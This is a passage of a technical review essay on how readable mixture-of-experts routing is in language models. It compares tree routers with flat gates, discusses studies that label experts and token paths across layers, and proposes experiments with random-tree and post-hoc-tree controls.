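Small errors also add up along a path. If a reader predicts each decision correctly 90 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, the reader will get every decision right on 59 per cent of five-decision paths and 35 per cent of ten-decision paths. To get all ten decisions right 90 per cent of the time, the reader would have to predict each one correctly about 99 per cent of the time.

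Whether people find short paths easier to understand is a separate question. Brüggenjürgen and colleagues limit the depth of their trees because they expect large ones to become hard to understand, but the experiments they describe measure predictive performance. Izza and colleagues treat interpretability as a matter of short explanations and acknowledge that it has no rigorous definition. A study of readers should record their time and mistakes, and it should vary the depth of the relevant leaf separately from the size of the tree. In a balanced tree, one more level adds a single condition to each path but doubles the number of leaves, so if a study varied only the depth, researchers could not tell whether the longer path or the larger tree slowed people down.

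### An experiment that would settle the matter

A direct comparison would require training two language models that differ only in their routers. Each layer could have 32 experts of the same size and run one per token. One model would use a flat gate and the other a tree of depth 5. Both should train on the same text with the same balancing rule, measured over the same large batches. Both routers should also receive a gradient that compares the chosen expert with alternatives, as Santoni's Yggdrasil does. Otherwise, any difference in readability might come from the training signal instead of the tree. Training each model several times would show whether the same descriptions reappear.

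A language model would then write descriptions from one collection of documents, and a second model or a group of people would use them on another. For both routers, the judge should have to name the expert that ran on a given token, shown in its context. The judge would answer five yes-or-no questions for the tree, or read 32 descriptions and pick the best fit for the flat gate. If all the experts are used equally, guessing is right about 3 per cent of the time with either router. Measuring how many answers are correct and how long they take would test the claim that a path is easier to read, while avoiding F1 scores, which depend on how common each branch is.

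Two controls would make the result much more informative. One is a tree whose planes stay at their random starting positions while the experts train. Similar tokens already have hidden vectors that lie close together, so even a random plane may separate tokens in a way that someone can describe. If the random tree's splits were as readable as the trained tree's, the readability would come from the vectors, not from what the router learned.

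The other control is a tree built over the flat gate after training by repeatedly grouping experts whose rows of weights are similar. It would give the flat model 31 decisions to describe without changing how the model runs. If these were as easy to read as the trained tree's decisions, a developer could keep the flat gate and still give auditors a tree.

The last part of the experiment would flip decisions. A flip will usually make predictions worse because the model trained with the original choice, so the damage alone is little evidence of what the decision means. In a stricter test, the judge would read a node's description, see two tokens that took the same branch, and predict which token's prediction a flip would hurt more. Guessing would be right half the time. For the flat gate, the judge would read the expert's description, and the flip would replace that expert with the runner-up.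 The fairest comparison is with the last decision in the tree, where a flip also replaces just one expert.

Models with 125 million parameters would be a practical place to start. Sedghi and colleagues trained models of that size on 2.5 billion tokens with 32 GPUs. A clear win for the tree at that size would be good evidence for the claim, but a failure would be harder to interpret. If Cammarata is right that larger models learn narrower and more recognizable neurons, a small tree's nodes could be unreadable even if a large tree's nodes are readable.

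## What can be read from flat gates and from paths across layers

Researchers have already labeled hundreds of experts behind ordinary flat gates and tested those labels, so a tree router would have a strong baseline to beat. Flat models also give each token a path across layers, since it passes through one routing decision per layer.

### Labels for single experts

Herbst and colleagues label an expert by what it does when it contributes most. Selection alone is a poor guide, because a selected expert may add almost nothing to the token's vector. They therefore rank passages by the expert's largest contribution to any token in them:

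contribution = routing weight × length of the expert's output vector

A language model reads the top 20 passages and the tokens the expert makes more likely at those points, then writes one sentence describing what the expert does. A second model reads ten passages where the expert was active and ten where other experts in the layer were active, and judges which ones fit the sentence.

They did this for every expert in 14 layers from three models. Most labels had F1 scores above 0.8, and those for Qwen3-30B-A3B often exceeded 0.9. The labels tend to be narrow. One expert in OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and another continues chemical names after pieces such as "amine". An expert in Qwen3 handles Iranian provinces, counties and districts. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts perform small linguistic or semantic tasks instead of covering whole fields such as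 biology.

They then tested 30 OLMoE experts on new sentences written from the labels alone. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, the expert should run at "the" and make "room" likelier. In most cases the labelled expert was the largest contributor to the target word or among the top eight. Since OLMoE runs only eight of its 64 experts per token, a place in the top eight means little more than that the expert ran. On sentences written for other experts, it ran in 20 per cent of cases, while an expert chosen at random would run on 12.5 per cent of tokens. The contrast between the two sets supports the labels, because the experts ran consistently where their labels fit and at roughly the ordinary rate elsewhere.

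Herbst and colleagues also use a measure that doesn't depend on written labels. They sort the vocabulary into clusters and measure how far the mix of tokens an expert promotes differs from the layer's average. In late layers the difference is much larger with 5,000 clusters than with 10, which they take as a sign that the experts have narrow tasks. But splitting a cluster into smaller ones cannot lower such a measure, so part of this gap would appear whatever the experts did.

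### Several unrelated uses for one expert

Lasy and colleagues begin by noting that text contains far more fine-grained categories than a layer has experts, so each expert has to handle many of them. An expert's categories could be related, like anatomy and diseases, or have nothing in common.

RouterInterp looks for these categories among the features of a sparse autoencoder. For each expert, it estimates how much removing each feature would change the router's choice, and keeps the 45 features with the largest effect. It then gives a language model passages where one of these features is active, including some where the expert runs and some where it doesn't. The language model uses these contrasts to write one description covering all the expert's uses.

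Each expert's uses are very mixed. One expert, for example, responds both to C preprocessor directives and to herbs and spices. Lasy and colleagues sorted the features into about 50 clusters by meaning and counted how many clusters each expert's top 20 features fell into. The average was 11.3 in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in the last layer of OLMoE. An expert whose top features all fell into one cluster would score 1, while random assignment would give about 16.6. The count gives every feature equal weight, though, so an expert with one main use and many rare ones can score as high as an expert with twenty equal uses.

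They suggest two reasons for the mixing. Categories that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering with each other, and balancing over small batches spreads each subject over many experts, an effect Qiu and colleagues measured.

Lasy and colleagues also ran Herbst and colleagues' labeling method through their own test, with its 15-to-85 mix of positive and negative passages.

| Source of the prediction | F1, gpt-oss-20b | F1, OLMoE |
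|---|---|---|
| Always answering "yes" | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| The expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Herbst and colleagues' method | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

Herbst and colleagues' method scored above 0.8 in their own test, but when Lasy and colleagues tested it on OLMoE, it barely beat always answering "yes", and 19 per cent of its descriptions were so narrow that they scored zero. The proportion of true cases among the test passages could explain much of the drop. A judge that recognizes 90 per cent of true cases and wrongly accepts 20 per cent of the others has an F1 score of 0.86 on ten passages of each kind, but only 0.59 on 15 true cases and 85 others. Herbst and colleagues also used passages where the expert contributed most strongly and accepted a rough fit, whereas Lasy and colleagues used passages where the expert ran at all and required a match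 in context.

The two accounts therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. An expert could close LaTeX brackets whenever it contributes strongly and still receive many tokens from recipes and medical texts. The accounts still disagree about whether one short label can describe the expert. Such a label isn't enough for someone reading a routing log, because the log records that the expert ran but not how much it contributed. Logging the size of the contribution as well would show when the label is likely to apply.

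Herbst and colleagues have separate evidence about the neurons inside experts. For each of 58 concepts, they looked for the single neuron that detected it best, and the best neuron in a mixture model usually detected the concept better than the best one in a dense model of similar active size. The search favors mixture models because it covers every expert in every layer, while a dense model has only one block per layer. Lasy and colleagues point out that the router can send unrelated tokens to an expert even if each of its neurons has a single function.

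*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) attributes expert use to the geometry of a layer's vectors. On this view, an expert corresponds to a subject only to the extent that the vectors for that subject lie close together, and how close they lie varies with depth.

### A flat gate built for inspection

Some designers have tried to make the flat gate itself easier to read. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, give each expert an "anchor", a learned vector in the same space as the tokens. The gate compares directions:

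score of expert i = τ × (x · anchor i) / (length of x × length of anchor i)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The learned number τ sets how strongly the gate favors the closest match.

The table shows the first layer's leading expert for some tokens in their example sentence, "The film was released in December 1995 and received positive reviews."

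| Token | Typical tokens of the leading expert | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| film | film, Qu, movie | 0.95 |
| released | recorded, released, built | 0.89 |
| December | August, September, July | 0.74 |
| 1995 | Tri, cost, red | 0.56 |
| positive | is, Bell, Mah | 0.81 |

Only the first three of the five choices are easy to explain. The remaining 0.19 of the weight for "positive" goes to the expert for months. In the first layer, the vector has also been through only one round of attention, so the successful rows may show little more than a lookup table would.

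Accuracy suffers little. With 256 experts in each of four layers, perplexity was 12.57 under one training schedule, compared with 12.45 for an ordinary flat gate, and 12.52 compared with 12.57 under another. Scoring takes about three times as much arithmetic, mostly to compute the anchors' lengths, which a finished model could calculate once and store.

The gain in readability is also small. Three language models rated how well each expert's typical tokens belong together, and the cosine gate's average was 0.12 to 0.18 points higher on a ten-point scale, a statistically negligible difference. Ternovtsii and Bilak credit the training recipe for the specialization and claim only that the cosine gate is easier to inspect. Even that claim overstates the difference. The length of x is the same for every expert, so a cosine gate picks exactly the experts that a flat gate would pick if all its rows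 of weights had equal length. An anchor is still a row of weights, and someone has to look at the expert's tokens to learn what it stands for.

The same researchers' next paper, *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), is more useful to an auditor because it tests the effects of blocking experts. Ternovtsii and Bilak trained 8,192 tiny experts, each of which responds to one direction and adds one vector. Judging by the words each expert's output favors, about 15 per cent of experts had a single clear category and 65 per cent had moderately mixed meanings. On relevant prompts, blocking one geographic expert lowered the probability of geographic words by 23 per cent, and blocking one time expert lowered the probability of time words by 34 per cent. Blocking the experts for numbers and for connectives such as "Moreover" did almost nothing, because the router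 rarely selected them on those prompts.

Blocking a random expert also had no effect, but that control is weak. The router selects four of 1,024 experts at a time, so a random one would almost never have run. Blocking another of the four selected experts would be a fairer comparison. Pushing the router towards a chosen expert also changed the output with ordinary flat gates, so such tests don't require anchors.

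### One decision in every layer

In the same paper, the model routes the word "bank" to different sets of experts in "muddy river bank" and "The central bank". Ternovtsii and Bilak describe the routes as 86 per cent different, which means that the two uses shared one of the four experts selected for each. This is only one pair of phrases, but a longer sequence of choices might separate such uses more reliably.

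Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, follow tokens through the whole model by recording the top-scoring expert in each layer. A path through Qwen3-30B-A3B is therefore a list of 48 expert numbers. They plotted 500 paths of the colon from Python type annotations, from prose where it introduces something, and from times such as 09:30. The paths for the three uses form visibly different bundles.

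It is unclear from the plot whether a colon's path reflects its function or the kind of text around it, because a colon in a type annotation always appears in code. Comparing different uses of the colon within one program would help to distinguish between these explanations.

Ye and colleagues explain the bundles with linear algebra. A gate with 128 experts can respond to at most 128 directions in a vector of 2,048 numbers. They split each vector into the part that lies in those directions, which determines the gate's choice, and a remainder that cannot affect it. Across six models, the first part predicts the current layer's top expert about 99 per cent of the time but the next layer's only about 35 per cent. The remainder predicts the next layer's top expert 65 to 75 per cent of the time. Each gate evidently responds to different directions from the previous layer's gate, so a sequence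 of coarse choices can add up to a fine distinction.

They also grouped tokens that took the same path through nine middle layers of gpt-oss-20b, in English, Chinese and Spanish text. One group contained words for exhibitions in English and Chinese. Another contained "cholesterol", "sugar" and the Spanish word for fat. These groups look far more coherent than the tokens sent to a single expert, but the method makes that likely. With 32 experts per layer, there are about 35 trillion possible paths through nine layers, so tokens that share a path probably had similar vectors to begin with.

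Their numerical test uses clusters of vectors instead of actual expert paths. They sorted the visible parts into 32 clusters in each layer, did the same with the remainders, and grouped tokens that shared a cluster in all nine layers. An automatic judge found at least 95 per cent of the groups interpretable in both cases. But ten tokens from a visible-part group included 4.3 different ones on average, compared with 1.1 for a remainder group, which mostly contained repeats of one token. So the visible part groups different words with related uses. Lasy and colleagues suggest that paths may be easier to interpret than experts, but no one has yet tested paths the way they tested experts, by checking whether a written description predicts routing on new text.

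Anyone logging a token's path also has to decide which forward pass to record. The experts that run when the model takes a colon as input differ from those that ran one step earlier, when it predicted the colon. *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* (2026) records the earlier pass to compare the contexts that lead the model to predict the same token.

### Making the paths fewer

A complete path is usually too specific to label. In *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 24 layers and 16 experts per layer, which allows about 10^29 paths. They counted 6.26 million different paths over 7.18 million tokens, so most tokens took a path that no other token took. That many tokens could only fill a small fraction of the possible paths, which the paper describes as the tokens clustering.

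To address this, Gu and colleagues give four consecutive layers the same router weights. A token's vector changes little from one layer to the next, so the shared router tends to repeat its choice. After they matched up the expert numbers between layers, consecutive choices agreed 85.6 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent with separate routers. The number of different paths fell to 5.11 million, and the information in a path fell from 22.20 to 21.14 bits. A sample of this size can show at most 22.8 bits, so the 22.20 figure is close to the limit and the true difference may be larger.

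Fewer paths did not cost accuracy.

| Test | Separate routers | Shared routers |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, 0.9 billion parameters | 12.91 | 12.29 |
| Average of 8 tasks, 0.9 billion parameters (%) | 47.5 | 49.6 |
| Average of 12 tasks, 16 billion parameters (%) | 48.4 | 50.3 |

A smaller experiment matters more for auditing. After 5,000 of 400,000 training steps, Gu and colleagues listed the most frequent paths and restricted the model to those for the rest of training. The model averaged 48.9 per cent with 500 paths, 48.2 with 100 and 46.2 with 10, compared with 48.7 without the restriction. A person could describe 500 paths one by one, and nine bits would be enough to record which one a token took. The obvious next step is to label the paths and test the labels on new text.

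Sharing routers also weakens the link between the path and the output. When Gu and colleagues randomly shuffled the experts in every layer, perplexity rose by more than 5,000 per cent with separate routers but only 237 per cent with shared ones. They count this as robustness, but it also means that the experts are more interchangeable, so knowing which one ran explains less about the result.

*Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* (Cowsik, He and Gromov, 2025) drops the fixed order of layers. Most of the model is a pool of transformer blocks. At every step, a router sends each token to one block in the pool, so a token can pass through the same block more than once. A token can attend only to tokens in the same block at the same step, so its path also determines which other tokens it can draw on.

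Some frequent paths in their language model collect forms of "to be" or the ends of sentences. In an image model of the same design, frequent paths collect edges and flat areas of color, while rare ones collect brass instruments or puzzle pieces. Path frequency in the language model follows a power law, falling roughly as rank to the power −1.2. But a language model with random weights shows a similar pattern, with an exponent of −1, and a random image model also groups similar patches, though by superficial features. Uneven path use and groups of similar inputs are therefore weak evidence that training produced the structure. The path groups of Ye and colleagues would be more convincing if they were compared with groups from an untrained model.

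The version with one path per token was slightly worse than a GPT-2 model with the same number of active parameters, with a validation loss of 2.754 against 2.720. Using two blocks at each step lowered the loss to 2.674, with slightly more active parameters. But each token then follows up to 2^24 (about 17 million) paths at once, so a reader can no longer trace a single path through the model.

### A readable route can be a poor one

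Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, tested whether the router chose experts well. They took correct solutions that Qwen3-30B-A3B had written for hard mathematics problems. At each token, they replaced the eight experts chosen in the last layer with each of 32 alternative sets of eight, sampled from the 32 experts with the highest scores. They then compared the probabilities that the original set and the alternatives gave to the next token of the solution.

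The table groups tokens by their average probability under the alternatives: above 0.9 (confident), between 0.5 and 0.9 (ambiguous), or 0.5 and below (fragile).

| Tokens | Share of tokens | Chosen route was the best | Probability, chosen route | Probability, best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 78.7% | 51.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Ambiguous | 14.3% | 1.5% | 77.9% | 88.9% |
| Fragile | 6.9% | 0.8% | 40.2% | 60.6% |

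On fragile tokens, the router's choice is about average among close alternatives. At least one alternative beat the chosen route 99.2 per cent of the time, but a route picked at random from the 33 would also be beaten about 97 per cent of the time. The chosen route was in the top ten 36.7 per cent of the time, slightly more than the 30.3 per cent expected by chance. The other three models that Yoon and colleagues tested also had large gaps on fragile tokens, of 12 to 25 percentage points.

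The gap exaggerates what a better router could achieve, because Yoon and colleagues identified the best route using the next token, which a router doesn't have. To see how much of the gap a router could close, they retrained only the last router on about 2,000 correct solutions. Two models then solved slightly more competition problems within a given number of attempts. But on the original solutions, the average probability of fragile tokens fell from 37.5 to 35.0 per cent with the new router, though the set of fragile tokens also changed. It is therefore unclear whether better choices on fragile tokens produced the gain.

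Yoon and colleagues attribute the problem to training, which scores only the route that ran. The router gets no signal when an expert outside that route would have done better. The same is true of the simplified fast feedforward layer.

Other comparisons favor trained routers. *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (2026) compares actual routes with alternatives matched for expert load. The actual routes fit their tokens better in all 18 settings, with a median error ratio of 1.28. Gu and colleagues found that freezing the routers at random weights raised perplexity from 12.91 to 16.14. A trained router can easily beat arbitrary choices even if its choices among its highest-scoring experts are no better than average.

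A route can be easy to describe even if it doesn't lead to the best expert. If "December" goes to an expert, it can be correct to call that expert the one for months even when other experts would have predicted the year better. The hash rule in DeepSeek-V4's first expert layers is completely readable, but it assigns experts without regard to which would do best.

### The same vector or a new one

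A path across layers and a path inside one tree can look identical in a log, but their decisions depend on different vectors. Suppose a token has the vector (2, −1), and a router tests whether the first number is positive. At any tree node that uses this test, it is applied to the value 2, whatever the other nodes decide.

If the same test is in the second layer of a flat model, and we ignore attention, its answer depends on which expert the first layer ran. An expert that adds (−3, 0) makes the vector (−1, −1), and the answer is no. One that adds (1, 0) makes it (3, −1), and the answer is yes. Changing an early decision in a stack of layers changes the vector that the next test uses, whereas in a tree it changes which test comes next.

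This makes alternatives much easier to explore within a tree than across layers. From one saved vector, an auditor can compute all 31 node scores of a depth-5 tree and see where each change of direction would lead, without running any experts. To follow a change across layers, the auditor has to rerun the rest of the model, because later routers may choose differently and attention can carry the change to later tokens. Yoon and colleagues altered one layer at a time for each token. On fragile tokens, the best alternative gained 11.4 percentage points in the first layer and 20.4 in the last, where no later layer could alter the result.

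The conditions on a tree path are also easy to combine because they all describe one vector. Conditions from layers 5 and 20 describe two different vectors, separated by fifteen layers of computation. But a path across layers can reflect context that attention adds between layers, while a path inside one tree uses only what the vector already contains.

A language model with a tree in every layer has both kinds of path, one down each tree and one across the layers. With 24 layers and one depth-5 tree in each, a token's path can be recorded in 120 bits. A flat model that picks one of 32 experts in each of 24 layers produces a list of 24 expert numbers, which also takes 120 bits. The two records are the same length and can hold the same amount of information, so any advantage of the tree has to come from five yes-or-no decisions being easier to describe than one choice among 32.
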